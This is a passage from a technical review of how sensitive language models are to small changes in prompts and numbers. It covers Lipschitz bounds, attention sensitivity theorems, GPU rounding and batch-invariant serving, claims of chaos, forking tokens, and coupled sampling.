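A small bound may inevitably reduce accuracy, because a good language model has to predict very different continuations after prompts that differ only in the word "not". Accuracy fell less on easier tasks. A small transformer with a bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy on Shakespeare's text, with a lower loss than a standard baseline that Newhouse and colleagues thought might be poorly tuned. In their comparison of two image classifiers that were both about 45% accurate, the one with a bound of 15.2 stayed accurate under larger deliberately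 chosen changes to the images than the one with a bound of 7,618.8.

*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) examines which functions Lipschitz continuous transformers can approximate, and describes a large body of work on certified robustness, especially for vision. Lipschitz certificates suit images better than text because pixels, unlike words, can change by tiny amounts. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) reports that a Lipschitz constraint helped language models learn "impossible languages", artificial languages that break the patterns of human ones, but this benefit for learning does not certify any answer.

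### One changed symbol in a long prompt

Some theorems suggest that sensitivity is low. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) proves that replacing one input symbol changes the output at the final position by at most a constant divided by the input's length, so the effect of any one symbol is negligible in a long enough prompt.

Hahn's main example is PARITY, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones. Hahn argued that the transformer responds too weakly to a change in one symbol to keep track of the answer. Because changing one symbol reverses the correct answer, the paper is easy to miscite as evidence that transformers are highly sensitive to small changes.

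The proof uses the constraint that attention weights at each position add to 1. If every attention score lies between −B and B, no position can receive a weight above exp(2B)/(n − 1). With B = 1 and n = 1,000, this limit is about 0.7%, so a change at one position has little effect on any other. The number of layers is fixed, so the effect stays proportional to 1/n as the change passes through the network.

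The proof assumes that attention is soft, meaning that every position gets some attention, and that the size of the trained weights doesn't change as the input gets longer. The changed symbol can't be the last one, where the model produces its answer. The feed-forward part must also have a finite Lipschitz constant, and the network must have no normalization.

Even where the theorem applies, it may not usefully limit sensitivity for prompts of realistic length. With B = 10, exp(2B) is about 485 million, so the limit on a single attention weight stays above 100% until the prompt has about 485 million tokens. Hahn's theorem is compatible with the √n growth that Castin and colleagues found because large scores let many positions concentrate their attention on one token until n becomes exponentially large. The √n result also counts changes at all positions, while Hahn's concerns only the last.

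Normalization removes the guarantee. If averaging shrinks a vector and the difference between two versions of it to about 1/n of their original size, dividing by the vector's size restores the difference. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) notes that earlier researchers used this effect to construct a transformer that solves PARITY, although ordinary training failed to find such a solution. It also points out that the 1/n bound understates what transformers can do, because the bound suggests that even reporting the first symbol of a long string should be hard, yet transformers learn this well.

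### A bias towards low sensitivity

Hahn and Rofin wanted to explain why training avoids sensitive solutions that the architecture can represent. They measured average sensitivity, the number of single-bit changes that reverse the output, averaged over all strings of a given length. For strings of 101 bits, PARITY has an average sensitivity of 101, because changing any single bit reverses the answer. A majority vote has an average sensitivity of about 8, and a function that returns the first bit has 1.

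"Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?" proves that on long inputs, a transformer that computes a highly sensitive function must have fragile weights, meaning that tiny random changes to them usually make the function much less sensitive. Training is therefore unlikely to find such weights.

Their experiments fit this account. They trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible ten-bit strings, labelled by random functions, and had the trained networks label the rest. The resulting functions were less sensitive than the true ones. The theorem concerns very long inputs, a single output and networks in which every position can attend to every other, so it doesn't directly cover models that generate text.

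*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory from average sensitivity to individual strings. It proved that, for long enough inputs, a transformer with random weights almost surely has many strings on which few or no single-bit changes affect the output. PARITY has no such strings. The result doesn't cover all inputs, and a function can still be highly sensitive on others, as a majority vote is when the votes are almost tied.

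*Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions* (Vasudeva, Fu et al., 2025) measured sensitivity on real language and images by adding random noise to one token's embedding at a time and counting how often the prediction changed. In language tasks, transformers were less sensitive than LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. Transformers were about equally sensitive to every token, whereas LSTMs were more sensitive to recent ones. On images, transformers were less sensitive than several other architectures, and training them to be even less sensitive made them more robust to corrupted images.

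The bias towards low-sensitivity functions is relative and not unique to transformers. *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks* (2021) found that LSTMs also favour such functions, although they can represent sensitive ones. Low sensitivity can also be a disadvantage. According to *Trapped by simplicity* (2026), it can lead a transformer trained on noisy inputs to learn a simpler function than the correct one.

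This is consistent with the observation that an extra space changed nearly 5% of ChatGPT's labels. That sensitivity is mild compared with PARITY, where changing any single bit reverses the answer.

Low sensitivity in each forward pass doesn't guarantee low sensitivity in the generated text. Hahn and Rofin trained a transformer to solve PARITY by writing down the running answer after each bit. Each step depended only on the new bit and the previous answer, and the fragility almost disappeared, even for strings of about 300 bits. But when such a model works correctly, changing the first bit reverses every answer it writes.

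### Why a Lipschitz constant does not settle the question of chaos

Suppose a function is applied repeatedly to its own output, and each step multiplies the distance between any two inputs by at most L. After t steps, the distance has grown by a factor of at most L to the power t, so the Lyapunov exponent can't exceed ln L. If L is below 1, every distance shrinks, which rules out chaos. A finite L above 1 only limits how fast distances can grow.

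The chaotic logistic map has a Lipschitz constant of 4 over the interval from 0 to 1, which limits its Lyapunov exponent to ln 4, or about 1.39, twice the actual value. The non-chaotic version, whose multiplier is 3.3 instead of 4, has a constant of 3.3 and a limit of about 1.19. Both limits are positive, so we can't tell from them which map is chaotic.

An infinite Lipschitz constant doesn't establish chaos either. The square root function is infinitely steep at zero, but repeatedly taking the square root of any positive number converges to 1. Starting from 0.0001, the sequence is approximately 0.01, 0.1, 0.32, 0.56, 0.75.

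A Lipschitz bound on the forward pass limits changes in the logits, but not changes in the token that greedy decoding selects. Where the top two logits tie, an arbitrarily small difference in the logits can change the token. The map from input embeddings to the next token's embedding therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant around such ties, even if the network itself has a small one.

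## Rounding errors and different outputs at temperature zero

The same prompt often produces different text from one run to the next, even under greedy decoding, which removes the sampler's random draws. In 2025, Anthropic warned developers that results "will not be fully deterministic" even at temperature zero. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* guide describes outputs as only "(mostly) deterministic" when developers fix the random seed. The main cause is rounding, which can change the logits slightly between runs. When the top two logits are nearly tied, that is enough to change the token.

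### Why the order of addition depends on other users

Language models commonly run in BF16, a 16-bit number format that keeps two or three significant decimal digits. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart, and the computer rounds anything in between to the nearest one. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* by Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Starting with 1 + 0.0016 gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1. In FP32, a 32-bit format with steps 65,536 times finer, both orders give the same result for these numbers.

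The order can change because a GPU, the type of processor that runs most language models, divides its work among many cores. Suppose each request requires a sum of 1,000 numbers. When many requests arrive together, each core can take one request and add its numbers from first to last. With only a few requests, this method would leave most cores idle, so it is faster to split each sum into four blocks of 250, add the blocks on separate cores, and combine the subtotals. The two methods are mathematically equivalent but round differently.

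Servers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch depends on how busy the server is. The software chooses how to add numbers partly based on batch size, so a user's output can depend on how many other people are using the server.

Horace He gave this explanation in September 2025 in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The usual forward pass has no step whose result depends on which parallel core finishes first, although many engineers had blamed that unpredictable order for the different outputs. He multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result every time. A server that received the same requests in the same batches would return the same outputs, but no single user controls the batches.

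Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, confirmed this across several families of models. When the GPU model, software, number format and batch size were all fixed, repeated runs agreed to the last bit, whatever the other requests in the batch contained. The one exception was some software for models with weights compressed to integers, which added numbers in whatever order the cores finished.

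### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab tested how much this affects generated text by giving Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. Each reply was 1,000 tokens long. There were 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At token 103, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". This first split explains little of the variety, because the 992 replies must have split many more times to leave no text with more than 78 copies. (How one changed token leads to a different text is a separate question from how rounding changes the token.)

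The remedy is batch invariance, which means that the numbers computed for a request do not depend on which other requests the server processes with it. Engineers can achieve it by rewriting the kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the GPU, so that they add numbers in the same order at every batch size. An attention kernel, for example, can always split 1,000 entries into three blocks of 256 and one of 232, however many cores are free. With such kernels, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, the kernels increased the time needed to generate 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens from 26 seconds to 42.

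### Effects on accuracy and length

Yuan and colleagues measured how rounding affects test scores. They ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters at temperature zero in 12 set-ups, covering every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts (two or four) and three batch sizes. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, had a standard deviation across the set-ups of 9.15 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32.

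The AIME test has only 30 problems, so 9.15 points is fewer than three problems. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the standard deviation was 1.04 points. Averaging over several answers also reduced the variation. When Yuan and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each AIME problem at temperature 0.7, the standard deviation of the average accuracy was 1.7 points, and with 64 answers it was 0.4.

Answer length varied much more. For the same AIME problem, the standard deviation across set-ups averaged about 9,200 tokens for the DeepSeek model, which reasons at length before answering, and 211 tokens for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't. Part of this difference may come from the length limits, which were 32,768 tokens for reasoning models and 2,048 for the others.

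Server load alone can change many of a model's responses with little effect on accuracy. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 1,319 school mathematics problems to Qwen3-30B-A3B at three levels of load. The text changed on 790 problems (60%) and the final answer on 33 (2.5%). Accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. Salinas and Morstatter saw the same pattern when they added a space to ChatGPT's prompts.

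### Near-ties predict how often the text changes

If near-ties cause texts to diverge, we should be able to predict how often this happens from the size of the rounding noise and the number of near-ties. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested this with three models on three types of GPU in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*. In BF16, between 31% and 100% of problems, depending on the model and test, produced different text on at least two of the GPU types.

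Across 2.6 million token positions, the median logit margin was between 4 and 19, depending on the model, but about 1% of positions had a margin below 0.1. Switching GPUs typically changed the margin by 0.063 in BF16. That is too small to change the chosen token at most positions, but large enough to reverse some near-ties.

For small margins, the share of positions within a distance x of a tie was roughly ρ·x, with ρ between 0.06 and 0.17. If rounding changes the margin by Δ, the chance of a different token at one position is therefore about

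p ≈ ½·ρ·Δ

The factor of one half is there because only a change in one direction narrows the margin. With ρ = 0.1 and Δ = 0.063, p is about 0.3%. Over an answer of 300 tokens, the chance of at least one different token is 1 − (1 − p)³⁰⁰, or about 61%. Yuan and colleagues proposed storing the weights in 16 bits but calculating in FP32, which reduces Δ to about 0.00002 and the chance over 300 tokens to about 0.03%.

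Cooper and colleagues did the full calculation with the measured distributions of margins and noise. Across 18 combinations of model, test and method, the median ratio of predicted to observed divergence was 1.5. This is good evidence for the threshold explanation, especially since the observed rates ranged from 0.08% to 100%. The explanation also implies that cutting the noise to a tenth cuts the number of changed tokens to about a tenth. Greater precision therefore makes changes rarer, but only exactly equal results rule them out.

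A date change also produced differences that looked like hardware noise. The software for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the prompt, so experiments that ran past midnight compared different prompts. This alone made up to 37.6% of cases diverge.

### Deterministic serving in 2026

Since Thinking Machines Lab's demonstration, two widely used open-source programs for running language models, SGLang and vLLM, have added batch invariance as an option. SGLang's developers reported an average slowdown of 34% in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (September 2025) and recommended the option mainly for debugging and reproducibility. *BlockLock* (2026) found that vLLM's version more than doubled response time, and vLLM's *Batch Invariance* page still described the feature as a beta in November 2026.

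A deterministic mode can also slow down requests from users who didn't ask for it. *LLM-42* (2026) found that when one request in a batch required determinism, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels and throughput fell by 56%.

Newer designs add much less overhead. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes batch-invariant kernels for a large Chinese model with "minimal performance overhead". Xin and colleagues observed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that the batch affects the result only through the choice of kernel. When they fixed a few of the values that determine this choice, each token took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as in ordinary serving, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the built-in deterministic modes. BlockLock instead keeps the shape of the batch fixed, with an overhead of 5.4% to 6.9%.

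These guarantees generally hold only within one deployment. Changing the type of GPU or the setting for how the GPUs share the work can still change the output. Cooper and colleagues wrote kernels that gave identical results on three generations of GPU for the matrix multiplications that make up most of a forward pass. With these kernels, the text still differed between GPUs on only one problem, in one of the 12 combinations of model and test.

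An auditor may not need batch invariance to check past outputs. Cankaya points out that an operator could record the batch size for each forward pass, and the auditor could then repeat the calculation under the same conditions.

### The claim that rounding makes language models chaotic

Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Numerical Instability and Chaos* that rounding errors reveal chaotic behaviour in the network itself. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 general-knowledge questions from TruthfulQA and 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, and GPT-OSS-20B on 10 prompts from each dataset. They perturbed each prompt's embeddings, mostly in FP32, and measured the change in the final hidden state, the list of numbers from which the model calculates its logits.

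Their main measure is the absolute directional condition number. For a perturbation in a direction v of length 1, it is

κ(x, v) = |J(x)·v| ≈ |f(x + εv) − f(x)|/ε

where f is the map from the embeddings to the final hidden state, J is its Jacobian and ε is the length of the perturbation. It measures how many times longer a tiny perturbation in that direction becomes. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the most sensitive direction had a value of 615.3 (the largest singular value of the Jacobian, which is its spectral norm), and the least sensitive was close to zero.

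In exact arithmetic, the approximation on the right improves as ε shrinks. On a computer, Islam and colleagues found three regimes. In the constant regime, ε is so small that rounding erases the perturbation and the output doesn't change. In the chaotic regime, the perturbation survives rounding, but rounding errors determine the size of the response, which hardly depends on the perturbation's direction. In the signal-dominated regime, the perturbation's true effect outweighs the rounding errors, and the output responds more to perturbations in sensitive directions. At ε = 10⁻¹⁰, perturbations along directions with very different singular values grew by similar amounts, whereas at ε = 0.1, those along directions with larger singular values mostly grew more.

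To see how common sudden changes were, they moved each prompt's embeddings along a line in tiny steps and divided the change in the output at each step by the step's length. The table gives these slopes, the furthest the final hidden state moved from its starting point, and the average logit margin.

| Model | Prompts | Mean slope | Median slope | Largest drift | Mean logit margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
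| Llama-3.1-8B | TruthfulQA | 8,840,000 | 0 | 0.0146 | 0.535 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 3,780,000 | 0 | 0.000102 | 0.618 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | TruthfulQA | 263,000 | 0 | 0.000343 | 0.977 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | AdvBench | 676,000 | 0 | 0.000292 | 0.620 |

The slopes look alarming because they come from dividing small jumps by extremely small steps. Suppose each step is 10⁻¹⁰ long and rounding makes the output jump by 0.0001 on one step in ten. The slope at each jump is a million, so the mean slope is 100,000 and the median is zero. If the steps were half as long, the slope at each jump would double, even though the jump would be no larger.

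The largest drift, which is more informative, stayed between about 0.0001 and 0.015. The effect on the logits was also small. In three of the four rows, the smallest margin during the sweep equalled the average to four decimal places. In the fourth, the smallest margin was 0.504, still far from a tie, and the average was 0.535.

Islam and colleagues' remedy is also evidence of rounding noise. Without averaging, their estimate of the condition number in the most sensitive direction was above 900. When they added small random perturbations and averaged the outputs before calculating it, the estimate fell to about 600 with 10 samples and stayed there with more. That is close to the true value of 615, so the underlying function has an ordinary, finite sensitivity that rounding had obscured.

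The most striking evidence is a set of maps that show which of two tokens the model picks as the embeddings move in two directions. The maps contain between 779 and 866 separate patches rather than two regions with a clean border, and neighbouring points disagree about 16% of the time. However, Islam and colleagues chose starting embeddings that made the top two logits almost equal, and the maps extend only 10⁻⁸ from the centre in each direction. With exact arithmetic and a sensitivity of 615, the final hidden state would move by only about 0.000006 over that distance. The smallest drift in the table is about 0.0001, so the patches mostly reflect rounding noise.

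Near-ties are rare in real text. Cooper and colleagues found a margin below 0.001 at roughly one position in 10,000. At that rate, a reasoning model's 10,000-token output would contain about one near-tie.

Islam and colleagues have several reasons for calling this chaos. The smallest perturbations either vanish or grow rapidly in the early layers, which they call an "avalanche effect". The pattern appears in both models and both datasets, and it persists in BF16 and in a 64-bit format, though greater precision moves the boundaries between the regimes. Someone who can't control the rounding can't predict which of the nearly tied tokens the model will output, much as a forecaster can't predict the weather from imperfect measurements.

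The amplification is real, since a factor of 615 in one forward pass is large. But rounding alone can explain why some perturbations vanish and others grow. If a stored number can change only in steps of 10⁻⁹, a perturbation of 10⁻¹⁰ either disappears or becomes ten times larger before it reaches the first layer. Greater precision also reduces the number of changed tokens proportionally, whereas in a chaotic system it would only delay the separation. "Chaotic regime" is therefore misleading, and "noise-dominated regime" would be more accurate, although a full test for chaos also has to consider the generated text.

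Some of the paper's supporting claims are also weak. Islam and colleagues cite Hahn as proving that the condition number of attention grows exponentially with the length of the text, but Hahn's theorem puts an upper limit on the effect of changing one symbol, and that limit shrinks as the text gets longer. They say the largest perturbation that leaves the output unchanged varies by "four orders of magnitude" depending on its direction, but their figures range from 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹ to 7.0 × 10⁻¹¹, about a factor of four. They also suggest that rounding explains failure rates of 23% to 31% in systems of cooperating AI agents, but they didn't test any such system.

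Replacing a word in a prompt changes whole embeddings, by far more than a rounding error does. Because the perturbation is so much larger, the effects of rewording belong to the signal-dominated regime, and eliminating rounding differences would not remove them.

### Reproducibility and stability

A model is reproducible if the same input always gives the same output, and stable if similar inputs give similar outputs. A deterministic server guarantees only reproducibility. A model running on it might always answer "yes" to a question but always answer "no" when the same question ends with an extra space. A model can also be stable without being reproducible if rounding changes the wording of its answers but never their meaning.

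*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction and argues that deterministic testing can hide fragility. It reports that models which seemed perfectly reliable on standard prompts often failed when the prompts were paraphrased or reordered. This is a good argument against relying on one greedy answer per prompt, but not against deterministic computation. SGLang's deterministic mode accepts a separate random seed for each request, so testers can sample many different answers and still reproduce every one.

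Deterministic serving also makes stability easier to measure. If the server is batch-invariant and the sampling is greedy, any difference between the answers to an original prompt and an edited one must come from the edit.

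## How one changed token leads to a different text

Under greedy decoding, a small change to a prompt can go many tokens without showing in the output, because the model picks the same token with or without the change whenever the top token's logit leads the others by enough. Once one token differs, the model is continuing two different texts.

Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, give the exact condition for such a flip. Let a be the top token in the first run, and let Δz(v) be the amount by which the logit of token v differs in the second run. The second run chooses a different token exactly when some rival v satisfies

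Δz(v) − Δz(a) > z(a) − z(v)

The right side is the gap between the top token's logit and the rival's, and the left side is how much the perturbation reduces that gap. Only relative changes matter, so adding 5 to every logit has no effect.

Before the flip, each forward pass starts from the embeddings of the whole text, which differ only in the prompt, and passes them through a fixed number of layers. Software usually stores earlier results instead of recalculating them, but this changes only the rounding. As the text grows, the perturbation can reach the logits through more positions, but the number of layers stays the same, so it doesn't compound from token to token as gaps do in the logistic map. The flip then adds a difference as large as the gap between two token embeddings, however small the original perturbation was.

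### Splits happen at near-ties

Some of the clearest evidence comes from speculative decoding, which speeds up generation by having a faster method guess several tokens that the model then checks in one pass. The output should match ordinary greedy decoding, but checking several tokens together changes the rounding. *Vega-Fafnir* (Khan and R, 2026) compared ordinary decoding with this method and two other ways of running a small Qwen model, and recorded 296 first splits. All of them occurred where the logit margin was 0.375 or less, although only 10.9% of positions had margins that small. In a similar test, *Text Speeding Itself Up* (2026) found a median margin of zero at the splits, compared with 3.0 across all positions.

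Widening the margin between a model's top two logits also makes texts diverge less often. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) trained a model to do this. The training reduced token flips by 35% and the share of texts that diverged from 53.8% to 38.1%, but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

When a model outputs only a one-token label, it doesn't feed that token back in as input, so a difference can't grow. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) found that changing the batch size never flipped a classification label with a high margin. But when the model generated text from three prompts chosen for their margins, a token flipped within 4 to 14 steps, and 91 to 119 of the 128 tokens ended up different.

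### Jumps in place of steady growth

Jaca and colleagues followed the process in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B under greedy decoding. They used open-ended prompts, such as a request for a technical review of propulsion systems for interstellar travel, and added a perturbation of length 0.00035 or 0.0004 to the embeddings. They then compared the directions of the two runs' final-layer vectors over a sliding window of 16 tokens.

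In about 90% of pairs, the distance stayed small, and sometimes shrank, while the runs produced the same tokens. It jumped when the tokens first differed, then soon levelled off. Exponential curves generally fitted these data poorly, so a growth rate calculated from them is not very informative. For example, if the distance stays at 0.0001 and then jumps to 0.1, the average exponential growth rate up to the jump is 0.069 per token for a jump at token 100 and 0.0069 for a jump at token 1,000, even though the distance did not grow steadily in either case.

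Jaca and colleagues therefore also used the first-divergence time, the number of tokens generated before two runs choose different tokens. It varied widely between pairs of runs. They treat a short time as a sign of stronger chaos, but it could equally mean that the text contains many near-ties.

They also restricted how far back each position could attend. With a window of one token, the perturbation could not spread and the runs never split. With very small windows, they split almost at once. With intermediate windows, they never split either. The perturbation was too diluted to change the first few generated tokens, and after that the window held only generated tokens, which were the same in both runs. With large windows, the prompt stayed in view and the runs split, but later.

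Jaca and colleagues conclude that attention carries the perturbation forward. They are right, because no other part of the network moves information between positions. More surprisingly, the results with intermediate windows show that the perturbation lasts only while the model can still draw on the altered prompt. Traces can outlast the window because each layer can pass them one window further, but the model has only 28 layers, so the traces also run out. In the logistic map, by contrast, the current value carries the gap forward without further need for the starting point.

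Their remaining evidence comes from recurrence plots of single runs. Each is a grid with a dot wherever the model's vectors at two points in the text are close together. A diagonal line means that one stretch of text passed through nearly the same sequence of states as another. Plots of the last layer contained many short diagonals of varying length, as plots of Lorenz's chaotic weather equations do. This is consistent with chaos, in which similar sequences of states soon diverge, but any text that reuses phrases would also produce short diagonals.

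They also estimated the correlation dimension D, which describes how the share of pairs of points closer than ε grows with ε:

C(ε) ∝ ε^D

Doubling ε doubles this share for points spread along a line (D = 1) and quadruples it for points on a plane (D = 2). In chaotic systems, D is often not a whole number. The first-layer vectors behaved much like random ones, while the last-layer vectors lay on a structure with far fewer than 1,536 dimensions. Sampling at temperature 0.6 disrupted this pattern in the last layer and left the first layer largely unchanged. Jaca and colleagues infer that randomness suppresses the chaos. Another possible explanation is that greedy decoding produces more repetitive text, which would also confine the vectors to fewer dimensions.

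The paper acknowledges that the discreteness of tokens prevents a robust estimate of the largest Lyapunov exponent, that the text-level results come from one small model, and that the estimated dimension depends on the choice of distance measure. Its conclusion refers to evidence for "the possibility of such behavior", which is more cautious than the abstract.

### How long two runs agree

A wide spread of first-divergence times doesn't require chaos. Suppose, as in the earlier estimate for rounding errors, that each token has the same small chance h of flipping. The probability that two runs still agree after t tokens is then

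(1 − h)^t

For h = 0.001, half of all pairs have split by about token 693. A tenth split within the first 106 tokens, and another tenth still agree after 2,300 tokens.

This simple model roughly fits some data. When Khan and R had the language model check four guessed tokens at a time, 32% of 150 texts had diverged by token 64. A constant h would give 54% by token 128, and the actual figure was 60%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The simple model also fits the training experiment. If 53.8% of texts diverge and h then falls by 35%, the formula predicts that about 39% will diverge, close to the 38.1% that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty observed.

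A constant h, the chance that two matching texts diverge at the next token, fits less well when some prompts are much more fragile than others. Du and colleagues ran TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, in two 16-bit number formats. On 59 of 100 mathematics problems, the two runs produced different texts within the 256-token limit, and 33 of these 59 pairs diverged within about the first 50 tokens. If h were constant and the total were still 59, only about 16 pairs would have diverged that early.

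The flips are also not random. In the speculative-decoding test in *Text Speeding Itself Up*, the output for a given prompt diverged at the same position, and to the same token, whichever guessing method the software used. The near-ties are fixed features of the text the model is writing, so h mainly reflects an observer's not knowing where they are.

### Different text, same answer

Two texts can be worded differently without contradicting each other. For example, the replies about Richard Feynman first diverged where they named his birthplace in different but correct ways. In *Text Speeding Itself Up*, two thirds of the texts that had split from the original later shared a run of eight tokens with it. Counting differences position by position would miss these shared runs, because one extra word shifts everything after it.

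Du and colleagues measured agreement on both text and outcome. On the mathematics problems, TinyLlama produced the same text in both number formats 41% of the time and the same final answer 58% of the time. On programming problems, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct wrote identical programs only 26.2% of the time, but the programs passed or failed together on 97.6% of problems.

The same Qwen model did worse on mathematics, where changing the number format changed whether its answer was correct on 19 of 100 problems. It solved nine only in the first format and ten only in the second, so its accuracy barely changed, from 27% to 28%. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which answered 66% of the problems correctly, switched between correct and incorrect answers on just 2%. Two models are too few to show that more accurate models are generally more stable.

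### Forking tokens

Whether a flip matters depends largely on which token it changes. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues looked for forking tokens, which lead to a very different outcome when replaced. They had GPT-3.5 answer a question. Then, at every position in the answer, they replaced the original token with each alternative that had a probability of at least 5%, sampled 30 continuations from each, and recorded the final answers.

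In one example, the model had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. When the text was continued from any of the first 33 tokens, the most common final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. At token 34, the text named Mia Sara instead, and from then on most continuations gave that wrong answer. Other deciding tokens were less obvious. In one mathematics problem, the final answer depended on whether the model opened a parenthesis.

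The researchers analysed 30 questions from each of seven tasks. The share of answers with at least one abrupt change ranged from 0% in a task about coin flips to 63% in one about joining the last letters of names, and was between 7% and 43% in the other five. These figures count only changes along the answer the model actually wrote. The researchers also estimated the chance that a sampled answer would reach the end without taking any alternative that greatly changed the outcome. This chance averaged only 13% to 33%, depending on the task, because the small chances of taking each such alternative add up over a long text.

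These figures partly reflect uncertainty the model had from the start. If it gives answer A half the time and answer B the other half, some token has to determine which one it gives. Forking tokens show where this happens, but they don't show that a small change to the prompt would shift the probabilities of A and B.

Small samples can also make the odds seem to fluctuate more than they do. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on two models with 8 billion parameters, using at least 200 continuations for each alternative. Most of the fluctuation disappeared, leaving smooth curves with a few sharp changes, so the answer was sensitive to only a few tokens. These were fairly short answers to multiple-choice questions, and longer or more open-ended text may behave differently.

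### Feedback that absorbs changes

Feeding a model's output back into it can also make texts settle into a repeating pattern. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked models to paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the result, and so on for 15 rounds. The texts tended to alternate between two similar versions, so each paraphrase resembled the one two rounds earlier. This is much closer to the logistic map with a constant of 3.3 than to the chaotic version.

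The score for this pattern equals 1 when every text exactly matches the one two rounds before. On English sentences, Llama 3 70B scored 0.60 and Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.86. A single paraphrase of a text would score only about 0.32 against the original. The cycle persisted when the prompt or model changed from round to round. Replacing words with synonyms in 5% of the text after every round lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, and swapping words lowered it to 0.62.

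The cycles are approximate. Part of the stability comes from the procedure, which generated ten candidates in each round and kept the most probable. Each round also discarded all earlier versions, whereas ordinary generation keeps the whole text. The experiment still shows that feedback in a language model does not always amplify small edits.

Step-by-step reasoning, often called chain of thought, is a more practical case. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, treat each reasoning step as a function f of the previous step's result h and the prompt x, and assume that

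|f(h₁, x₁) − f(h₂, x₂)| ≤ γ·|h₁ − h₂| + C·|x₁ − x₂|

with γ below 1. After many steps, a prompt perturbation of length |δ| can then change the result by at most C·|δ|/(1 − γ). They conclude that longer reasoning reduces the effect of a perturbation but can never remove it.

The mathematics supports neither half of this conclusion. Both runs start from the same h, so the first step can add a difference of at most C·|δ|, and each later step can add the same amount. With γ = 0.5 and C = 1, the upper limit on the difference is |δ| after one step, 1.5|δ| after two and 1.75|δ| after three, so it rises towards 2|δ| instead of falling. An upper limit above zero also doesn't prove that any effect remains. The assumption that γ is below 1 rules out chaos from the start and conflicts with token flips, where a tiny difference in the logits causes a large jump.

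Their experiments are more informative. They gave four models many different prompts for each question and measured how much the answers varied. The answers generally varied less as the number of reasoning steps rose, until the trend levelled off. But the models did not reliably follow instructions about how many steps to use, so differences between questions may explain part of the trend. Du and colleagues found that models trained for reasoning reproduced their exact text 10 to 15 percentage points less often than comparable models. Both findings can be true, since longer reasoning gives more chances for a token to change, but different reasoning texts can still lead to the same answer.

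### Separating sensitivity from sampling noise

Above temperature zero, testers also have to separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of random sampling, which can be large. With the earlier probabilities of about 51%, 46% and 3% for "yes", "no" and "unclear", two independent draws differ 52% of the time even when both prompts give the same probabilities.

One solution is to use the same random draws for both prompts. In the Gumbel-max method, the software draws a number u(i) between 0 and 1 for each token i, calculates g(i) = −ln(−ln u(i)), and picks the token with the highest value of

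z(i)/T + g(i)

This selects each token with exactly its softmax probability. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) describes how a researcher can store the noise values g(i) and reuse them with a changed prompt. With the noise fixed, sampling becomes greedy decoding on shifted scores, so any difference between the texts comes from the prompt, apart from rounding effects. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) applies the same idea to comparisons between models.

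Reusing the random seed can be less reliable with sampling methods other than Gumbel-max. Suppose the software lines up tokens A, B and C along a scale from 0 to 1, with probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%, and draws 0.69. This falls in B's section, which runs from 0.3 to 0.7. If a new prompt changes the probabilities to 20%, 48% and 32%, B's section runs from 0.2 to 0.68, and the same draw picks C, even though B became more likely relative to both A and C. Gumbel-max prevents this, a property that *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) calls counterfactual stability. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) points out that the probabilities alone don't determine what the model would have written after a different prompt. A study that uses shared draws therefore has to specify its sampling method.

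Shared draws are most useful up to the first split. After that, the same noise acts on different texts and does little to keep them together. For final answers, it is often better to sample many times from each prompt and compare the two distributions. The total variation distance between distributions p and q is

TVD(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(k) − q(k)|

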